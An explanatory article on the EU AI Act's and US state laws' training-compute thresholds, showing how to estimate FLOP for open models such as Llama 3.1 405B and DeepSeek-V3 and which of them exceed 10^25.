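# Self-reported training compute of open models and regulatory FLOP thresholds

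## Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to decide which models carry legal duties. The best known is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have set similar thresholds at 10^26. Developers calculate the number themselves. Many developers of commercial chatbots don't publish it, but those who let anyone download their models often publish enough about the training for outsiders to calculate it too.

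The AI Act had no such rule when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict obligations and a spam filter would not. A model with thousands of possible uses fitted badly into that scheme. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes what followed from the viewpoint of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had complained about the gap in 2021. The European Parliament proposed a tiered regime for such models in June 2023, and that December the negotiators agreed on baseline duties for all of them, with lighter requirements for open source and stricter rules for models with systemic risk.

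The EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as large language models do. The duties for these models fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the market, even if the provider charges nothing or is based outside the EU.

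The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission applies the thresholds. They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, through its AI Office, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists no revised version.

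### FLOP, parameters and tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The same letters often stand for operations per second, which manufacturers use to describe a chip's speed. Laws on AI models use FLOP to count the total operations in a computation, however long it takes.

Annex A.3 of the European Commission's guidelines gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers train on, as 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand chips running at half that speed would need a little over three weeks.

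During training, the chips gradually adjust a large set of numbers inside the model, called its parameters. The developer first cuts the training text into tokens, each the size of a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the computer compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. The computer uses the parameters to process each token, so the amount of arithmetic grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text.

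A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough text. Among the anonymous models in Annex A.3, the European Commission puts one with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, at about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It puts another with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining is the long run over a very large body of data that gives a model its general abilities. It is the only stage that most published accounts describe in enough detail to calculate its compute. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive.

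The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the cumulative amount of computation, which includes pretraining, post-training and some data preparation. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that shows significant generality, and a model has systemic risk when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers cannot measure either property directly. In Section 2.1 of the guidelines, the European Commission says it could not precisely list the abilities and tasks that would make a model general-purpose, because these models and their uses vary so much. It also wanted a test that the many firms unsure of their status could run cheaply.

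Compute suits that purpose partly because it combines model size and quantity of data into one number, so the Commission needs one threshold instead of two. A recital of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mentions both, describing general-purpose models as having at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data.

The other advantage of training compute is that developers know it roughly before training starts, because they have to plan a large run and reserve the chips in advance. At that stage, they can only forecast test scores. Under the guidelines (Section 2.3.2), providers should therefore estimate their cumulative total before the large pretraining run begins, and a provider that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. A regulator that relied on test results alone would usually learn of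 a model later.

The Act treats cumulative compute as a relevant measure for identifying the most capable models. The European Commission still uses this measure but concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that training compute does not determine capability for the most advanced models, because developers now also improve capability after training, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or by sampling many answers to one question. This objection concerns whether the threshold picks out the right models. Even if compute is a poor proxy for capability, a developer can still know its compute early.

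### The thresholds in EU and US law

| Line | Where it stands | What it means for a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: Commission guidelines, Section 2.1 | A sign that the model is general-purpose, if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: AI Act, Article 51(2) | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | The model comes within the state's rules for frontier AI, meaning the largest and most advanced models |

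The two European thresholds differ in legal weight. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is in the Act itself, while the 10^23 FLOP threshold is in guidelines that the Commission can revise.

The Commission has already changed the threshold once. The working paper it released for consultation in spring 2025 suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of that paper with the final guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission based that figure on a list of reference models, several of which had taken less than 10^23 FLOP to train. According to a footnote in the final guidelines, it dropped those models because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, which made them poor examples of what the Act should cover. The eight models now in Annex A.3 have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and their estimated training compute ranges from 7.5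 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 10^23 threshold is therefore near the bottom of the range for models of about a billion parameters, and one of the Commission's own examples falls below it.

The European Commission's guidelines consider both training compute, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and type of output when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission gives the most weight to language, because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A chess program or a weather model falls outside the criterion whatever its compute. A model that meets both parts can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

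The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also a presumption. A provider can try to rebut it, and the Commission can decide to put a model below the threshold in the stricter class. Unlike the lower figure, it is set by statute, and a provider that crosses it has obligations unless the Commission accepts its arguments.

The US state laws apply above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, reserves its heavier duties for developers whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, first passed with a test based on compute spending, but the amended version has the same revenue condition as California's law. The EU's systemic-risk class has no revenue condition, so it would include a small firm or research institute that trained a model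 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below the American thresholds. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, but Ansari lists the order as revoked.

### Open models and free and open-source models

Here, an open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are most of a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further. An open model may still have a restrictive licence.

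The AI Act's exemptions cover a smaller group. A provider qualifies only if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publishes the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. Under Section 4.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, the information on use must cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. The provider does not have to release the training data.

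All four rights have to be present. The Commission's examples of licences that fail are familiar from the terms on which companies release models:

- permission for research or non-commercial use only;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- a clause under which firms need a further licence once their monthly users exceed a set number;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The clause on user numbers shows how strict the test is. It may affect only a handful of very large companies, while everyone else uses the model for free. But because it makes the right to use the model conditional, the provider loses the exemption altogether and owes the same documentation as a provider that keeps its weights secret. The Act exempts open-source providers because free release helps research and innovation, and because publication already gives the transparency that the documentation would otherwise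 supply. A developer that withholds a right for commercial reasons provides less of these benefits.

Monetisation can also disqualify a model. The European Commission considers a model monetised if its provider charges for it, makes it free for academic but not commercial use, or requires users to buy support to get access. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts, unless the data are used only for the model's security. Providers can still offer optional paid services or premium versions with extra features alongside a model that is truly free.

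A licence may require credit for the author and require modified versions to be distributed on the same or comparable terms without losing the exemption. It is less clear which safety clauses are allowed. Section 4.2.1 states that use should be free of restrictions apart from those on attribution and distribution, but it later accepts specific limits on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the limits are proportionate and do not discriminate. The Commission gives no example of an acceptable clause, so a provider whose licence has a long list of forbidden uses cannot be sure that it qualifies.

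### What changes for an open model above 10^25 FLOP

Below 10^25 FLOP, a provider that meets the conditions does not have to draw up technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their products, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, the technical documentation includes the computational resources that went into the model. For an exempt model, the developer's own published report may therefore be the only account of its compute.

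Whatever the licence, every provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the content it trained on. These obligations remain because, as the European Commission explains in Section 4.1, releasing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

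Above 10^25 FLOP, the three exemptions no longer apply, even under the most permissive licence, and the provider has four more duties. It must evaluate the model using standard protocols, including adversarial tests in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack. The last duty is awkward to apply to open models because, although keeping the weights secret can matter before release, anyone may hold a copy afterwards. The guidelines do not explain what protection against theft should then involve.

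Suppose that a company in Asia trains a language model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and puts it on a public repository under a licence with no restrictions on use. The EU requires little from the company beyond a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data. If the model had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the company would have to meet the full list of obligations, even with the same licence and the same published information.

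A model can also cross the threshold after its release. The Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life (Section 2.2), and it expects providers below the threshold to keep tracking the model's total compute throughout that life. A developer that continues training a published model may therefore lose the exemptions for it. Different rules apply if another developer does the further training.

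### Dates

The duties on providers of general-purpose models, with and without systemic risk, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including by imposing fines, only since 2 August 2026.

Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but not this deadline. An overview on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, still gives 2 August 2027 for these models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also keeps August 2025 for the start of the duties and August 2026 for enforcement.

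The transition covers an older model for its whole life (Section 5.3). Because the European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as a continuation of that model, an updated version that uses the same pretraining run would seem to keep the 2027 date. A new pretraining run produces a new model, and the provider's duties for it apply from the day of release. For older models, the Commission does not require retraining, or information about past data that a provider could recover only with disproportionate effort, but the provider must disclose and justify the gap.

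Enforcement began with the obligations that the open-source exemption leaves in place. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Another set covered model safety and security, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

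## Calculating FLOP from an open model's report

Annex A.2 of the guidelines lets a provider estimate training compute by any method that is accurate enough, and describes two common ones. An architecture-based estimate starts from the size of the model and the amount of training text, while a hardware-based estimate starts from the chips and how long they ran. Some developers of open models publish the numbers needed for both, so an outsider can calculate the total both ways and compare the results.

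### From parameters and tokens

Each round of prediction and adjustment in training is one full pass. The model makes its predictions in the forward pass, and in the backward pass the computer works back from the errors to find the adjustment for each parameter. The European Commission defines the architecture-based estimate as the number of full passes multiplied by the number of operations in each. For some large, dense language models, Annex A.2.2 offers a shortcut:

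C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations used in training per parameter per token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per token. The backward pass contains two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate the change to the parameters. These add four operations, for a total of six.

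The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) for this formula. The paper leaves out the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, while the guidelines count all the parameters. The Commission's version therefore overcounts a little, but the table is a small share of a very large model's parameters.

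D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One model in Annex A.3 trained 164 times on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so the Commission puts D at about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would give a figure 164 times too low.

The shortcut also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context (the stretch of text it processes at once). These comparisons use no parameters of their own, and they take more operations per token as the context gets longer. For a standard transformer, formulas from Kaplan and colleagues imply that the ratio of omitted operations to those counted by 6 × P × D is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). At a width of 7,000 and a context of 4,096 tokens, the omitted operations are about 5%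 of those counted. At 128,000 tokens, they are about one and a half times those counted, so the shortcut would miss more than half of the total.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore wrote that attention can be ignored when the model's width is greater than one twelfth of the context length. The European Commission repeats this condition in a footnote to Annex A.2.2 but, apparently by mistake, compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. One twelfth of a 128,000-token context is less than 11,000, and every model that the guidelines might cover has at least hundreds of millions of parameters, so all of them would pass. A provider that trained mainly on very long texts could satisfy the footnote and still get a FLOP figure that is far too low, although it would then miss the accuracy standard in the same annex.

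### From chips and hours

The hardware-based formula in Annex A.2.1 is

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average utilisation as a percentage. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it mixes types of chip, it uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. An outsider seldom needs N and L separately, because developers tend to publish the product of the two as chip-hours.

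The method works for models to which 6 × P × D does not apply. In Annex A.3, the Commission uses it for an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. At 45%, it would be 0.97 × 10^23. Whether the model exceeds the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models therefore depends on the assumed utilisation rate.

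Chips never sustain their peak speed over a whole training run, because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another, and sometimes they fail. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using up to 20 of the processing units on each chip for communication, which left fewer for arithmetic.

Annex A.2.1 does not define utilisation precisely. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was active, which can be close to 100% even when the chip performs only a small fraction of the operations it could. The Commission's formula needs that smaller fraction. In its instructions for benchmarking a large Meta model, Nvidia calculates it by dividing the operations the model requires by the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. If a provider puts this number into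 the formula, the hours and the peak speed cancel out, and the result is the provider's architecture-based estimate again. The hardware-based method is an independent check only if the provider measures the operations on the chips or an outsider takes the utilisation rate from another source.

A utilisation rate taken from another source can be badly wrong. One language model in Annex A.3 has a billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation and puts the model's training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6 × P × D formula, it would have needed about 110 trillion tokens for that total, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes an estimate for Llama 3.2 1B, an open Meta model of the same size. With 9 trillion tokens, the total is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP,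 a twelfth of the Commission's figure. The Commission does not name its model, so the two may have little else in common, but 110 trillion tokens is still hard to believe. Either the chips averaged far less than 50% utilisation, or the hours include a lot of work besides ordinary training passes.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is a dense model, which makes it the simplest case. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so

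6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta states the same total, 3.8 × 10^25, for pretraining. The match suggests that Meta used the same approximation, so it is stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for the actual compute. Two more detailed counts differ from the shortcut, and from each other, by less than 10%. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token to train this model, against 2,430 billion from the shortcut, which leaves the total at 3.8 × 10^25. Nvidia gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is about 2,650 billion per token, or 4.1 × 10^25 in total.

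The hardware-based estimate uses the chip-hours in the model card, the fact sheet that a developer publishes with a model. The copy in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. It also gives 39.3 million hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 combined, and using that figure by mistake would raise the estimate by more than a quarter. The 405B figure equals 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The two methods agree if the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed.

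This agreement is weak evidence by itself, since 35% is the rate that makes the two totals equal. Measured speeds are a better check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 380 to 430 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 38% to 43% of peak. At those speeds, 30.84 million chip-hours would give between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A plausible reason this exceeds the paper's 3.8 × 10^25 is that the paper's figure covers only pretraining, while the model card's hours include all the chip time that training required. Meta also continued training on longer contexts and then did post-training, and interruptions may have taken up some of the hours.

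At the 50% utilization rate that the Commission assumes in its examples, the hardware-based estimate would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 45% above Meta's own figure. Every estimate is at least 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so these differences don't affect whether the model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost as many as Meta used. Unlike Meta's model, DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that parts of it consist of many parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues explain that each token goes through one expert that all tokens share and 8 others out of 256. The chips do no arithmetic with the experts that aren't picked, and the parameters they do use for a token are called active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3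 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters out of a total of 671 billion.

This is why the European Commission limits its shortcut to dense models. P in the guidelines is the total number of parameters, and for a dense model the total and the active number are the same. For a mixture-of-experts model, Annex A.2.2 leaves the provider with the general rule, passes multiplied by operations per pass, and gives no adapted formula. The usual adaptation is to put the active parameters in place of P, as in *UberWeb*. For DeepSeek-V3, that gives

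6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters in the same calculation gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. That would put DeepSeek-V3 at six times the 10^25 threshold and above Llama 3.1 405B, when it actually took less than a tenth of Llama's compute. The higher figure is impossible given the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours that DeepSeek reports. Even if every chip had run continuously at its fastest published speed, the total would have been about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the mistaken figure.

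DeepSeek's table of training costs for DeepSeek-V3 is in chip-hours and dollars. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP often called "reported" is derived from the published tokens and active parameters. The closest DeepSeek came to giving its own figure was five months later, when Zhao and colleagues estimated that training took about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more than the derived figure. Part of the difference could come from a small extra module that DeepSeek trained alongside the main model to predict one token further ahead. The 37 billion active parameters may leave this module out, since users can discard it when they run the model.

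The hardware-based estimate has to use the H100's peak speed for the H800. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with export rules, and according to Zhao and colleagues it differs from the H100 in its slower links between chips and slower high-precision arithmetic, which language models hardly use. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the 2.788 million GPU-hours give about 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

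| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 405 billion (all) | 37 billion of 671 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Architecture-based estimate | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |
| Hardware-based estimate at 50% of 16-bit peak | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Utilisation at which the two estimates agree | 35% | 33% |

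The last row supports the lower estimate for DeepSeek-V3. If the architecture-based total is correct, two companies with different chips and different designs reached nearly the same utilisation, and Meta's measured speeds imply a figure not much higher. The 50% figure looks too high for both.

DeepSeek's published numbers are also consistent with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, which matches the pretraining figure in the cost table. Extending the model's context took another 119,000 hours and post-training 5,000. The architecture-based estimate covers only pretraining, but the two later stages account for only 4% of the hours. The total of 2.788 million hours excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs. The Commission does not require those either, as long as they contributed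 only what the engineers learned from them. Whether DeepSeek should add the compute for generating data is a separate question.

### The 30% margin

Annex A.2 requires a provider's estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

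With this margin, an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 allows for a true value between 2.3 and 4.3 × 10^24, and an estimate of 5.0 × 10^24 allows for one between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10^24. Each estimate is outside the other's range, so a provider could not use the two methods interchangeably and claim to meet the standard with both. The 3.7 × 10^24 that follows from DeepSeek's own figure for FLOP per token is within both ranges. All of these figures are well below 10^25.

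The 30% margin matters for models nearer the threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 30% higher, the model used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and is over the threshold. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side. The Commission applies the margin to the estimate, not to the threshold, so a provider that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 cannot subtract 30% and treat its model as exempt from the presumption. Annex A.2 has no rule for a range that includes the threshold. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith has met the accuracy standard, but it could still find later that its model had exceeded the threshold.

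Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model from the same family, falls above or below the 10^25 FLOP line depending on the method. The card in Microsoft Azure's catalogue gives 7.0 million H100-hours for it. If Meta trained it on the roughly 15 trillion tokens it reports for the Llama 3 corpus, 6 × P × D comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line even with 30% added. The hardware-based estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 at 50% utilisation, above the line, and 8.7 × 10^24 at the 35% that fits the 405B model. The token count deserves more weight, because Meta knows how much text it used, while the 50% is an outsider's assumption. But the token-based estimate implies that the chips averaged only 25% of peak, low even compared with the 405B model, so some of the hours may have gone into work that the token count misses.

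### Precision

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths, and they process shorter numbers faster but less exactly. Most developers used to train in 16-bit formats, but DeepSeek did most of the heavy matrix multiplication for DeepSeek-V3 in an 8-bit format and kept 16 or 32 bits for the more sensitive steps. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second applies to 16-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia gives 1,979 trillion for 8-bit.

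Annex A.2 requires providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though it takes about half the chip time. If the Commission had weighted operations by precision, a developer could have nearly halved its reported compute by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training without changing the model's size or data.

The rule has no effect on an architecture-based estimate, because the same parameters and tokens require the same number of operations in any format. Switching to 8 bits only shortens the run. In a hardware-based estimate, the rule decides which peak speed to use. At 50% utilisation, DeepSeek-V3 comes to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak and 9.9 × 10^24 using the 8-bit peak. The second figure is just below the 10^25 threshold and three times the architecture-based estimate. Neither peak is quite right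 for a run that mixed formats, and the European Commission gives no guidance on mixing them. The main problem, though, is the 50%, because a utilisation rate only makes sense for the peak speed it was measured against. The architecture-based figure implies that DeepSeek's chips averaged about 17% of their 8-bit peak. An outsider who doubles the peak speed without lowering the utilisation will usually get a figure that is far too high.

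The choice of number format can still push a new model over the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a company reserves 4 million H100-hours and expects to use the chips at half their peak. Training in 16-bit would take about 7 × 10^24 operations. Training in 8-bit for the same number of hours would take 1.4 × 10^25, if the chips reach half of their higher 8-bit peak.

### Recomputed activations

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. Under Annex A.1, providers need not count this recomputation, which saves memory but does not affect what the model learns.

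With full recomputation, the chips repeat the whole forward pass. Each parameter then needs eight operations per token instead of six, so a quarter of the work is recomputation. An architecture-based estimate needs no correction because its factor of 6 already excludes the repeated work. A hardware-based estimate needs one if it uses operations that the provider measured on the chips. A provider that measured 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with full recomputation could subtract a quarter and report 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. A provider that calculated utilisation by Nvidia's method has already excluded the repeated work, so subtracting it again would make the estimate too low.

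The correction would be small for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek recomputed only the normalisation steps, which keep values within a workable range, and one part of the attention calculation. It describes the extra computation as minor.

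## Which open models cross the thresholds on their own figures

The calculation for DeepSeek-V3 multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and it works for any open model whose developer publishes both numbers. For some models whose developers don't, the best figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that works from whatever evidence developers make public.

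The table gives pretraining estimates, which are lower than the cumulative totals that the AI Act compares with 10^25 FLOP. An estimate well above 10^25 is therefore enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk, but one below it suggests that a model is under the threshold only if the gap is large enough to cover the compute used after pretraining.

| Model | Release | Basis of the estimate | Pretraining estimate (FLOP) | Position |
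|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Meta: total in FLOP, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over 10^25, under 10^26 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI | 3.0 × 10^25 | Over 10^25, under 10^26 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Over 10^25, under 10^26 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI | 1.8 × 10^25 | Over 10^25, under 10^26 |
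| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | DeepSeek: 33 trillion tokens, 49 billion active parameters | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3% below 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI | 7.9 × 10^24 | 21% below 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | Meta: about 15 trillion tokens, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 37% below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | DeepSeek: 45 trillion tokens, 16 billion active | 4.3 × 10^24 | 57% below 10^25 |
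| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | Meta: about 40 trillion tokens, 17 billion active | 4.1 × 10^24 | 59% below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek: 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 billion active | 3.3 × 10^24 | 67% below 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Moonshot AI: 15.5 trillion tokens, 32 billion active | 3.0 × 10^24 | 70% below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | DeepSeek: 32 trillion tokens, 13 billion active | 2.5 × 10^24 | 75% below 10^25 |
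| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Meta: about 22 trillion tokens, 17 billion active | 2.2 × 10^24 | 78% below 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion active parameters, no token count | Above 10^25 if trained on more than 16 trillion tokens | Undetermined |

Four of these models are over 10^25 FLOP on pretraining alone, and eight are under it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 could be above or below it. None of the estimates reaches the American threshold of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B comes closest, at 38% of it.

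### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest case because Meta published a total almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the true figure were 30% lower, it would still be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The run passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the largest Llama 3 model took almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, which came out a year earlier. The same report gives 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, so its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below a 10^25 threshold.

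Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, reports that Austria's regulator RTR also puts the model at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This shows that at least one national authority regards the model as over the threshold, but it adds little evidence about the compute, since RTR probably started from Meta's published figures.

Because Meta released the model in July 2024, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. From then on, Meta will have to meet all the obligations for a systemic-risk model, whatever the licence.

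Meta could try to rebut the presumption before then by arguing that a three-year-old model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The presumption holds until the Commission accepts such an argument.

The same model falls outside the US state laws because it is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP short of 10^26, even though Meta easily meets the revenue condition. For a dense model of this size, that gap is equivalent to training on about 25 trillion more tokens.

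### Models over the line on outside estimates

Epoch AI also estimates that Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their weights are public, although Mistral's free licence covers only research and non-commercial use. The three estimates vary considerably in quality.

The estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is the most reliable, because Epoch AI calculated it from the parameter count and dataset size. At 340 billion parameters, it corresponds to about 9 trillion training tokens. The true figure would have to be about 44% lower for the model to fall below the 10^25 threshold.

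Epoch estimates that Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and labels the estimate "high-precision". It based this figure on the training time, xAI's available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. The estimate depends on outsiders' assumptions about how many chips xAI used and how fast they ran, and the utilisation rate alone can change such an estimate by half. But the true figure would have to be less than a third of the estimate to fall below 10^25.

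The figure for Mistral Large 2 is the weakest. Epoch estimated it from information about the training cluster, an estimate for the earlier Mistral Large, and Mistral Large 2's test scores. The estimate for the earlier model is its reported training cost divided by the price a French cloud company charges for chips. Epoch labels the result "low-precision".

To estimate a model's compute from its test scores, Epoch collects benchmark scores for models with known compute and fits a curve for each benchmark relating score to compute. It uses each curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by removing models with known compute one at a time and estimating each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by up to about five times. If the estimate for Mistral Large 2 were 2.2 times too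 high, the model's actual compute would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly under the 10^25 threshold.

In the same test, the benchmark method tended to overestimate compute for open models near the threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25, compared with Epoch's direct figure of 7.9 × 10^24. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it gave 2.0 × 10^25, compared with a direct figure of 6.3 × 10^24. Both models would have been wrongly placed above the threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. A likely reason is that these models achieved better scores per operation than the models on which Epoch fitted its curves, so the method overestimated the compute used to train them.

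If the three developers had placed these models on the EU market by August 2025, they also have until 2027 to comply. The training compute totals for their models are outside estimates, unlike Meta's, so each developer would first have to calculate its own.

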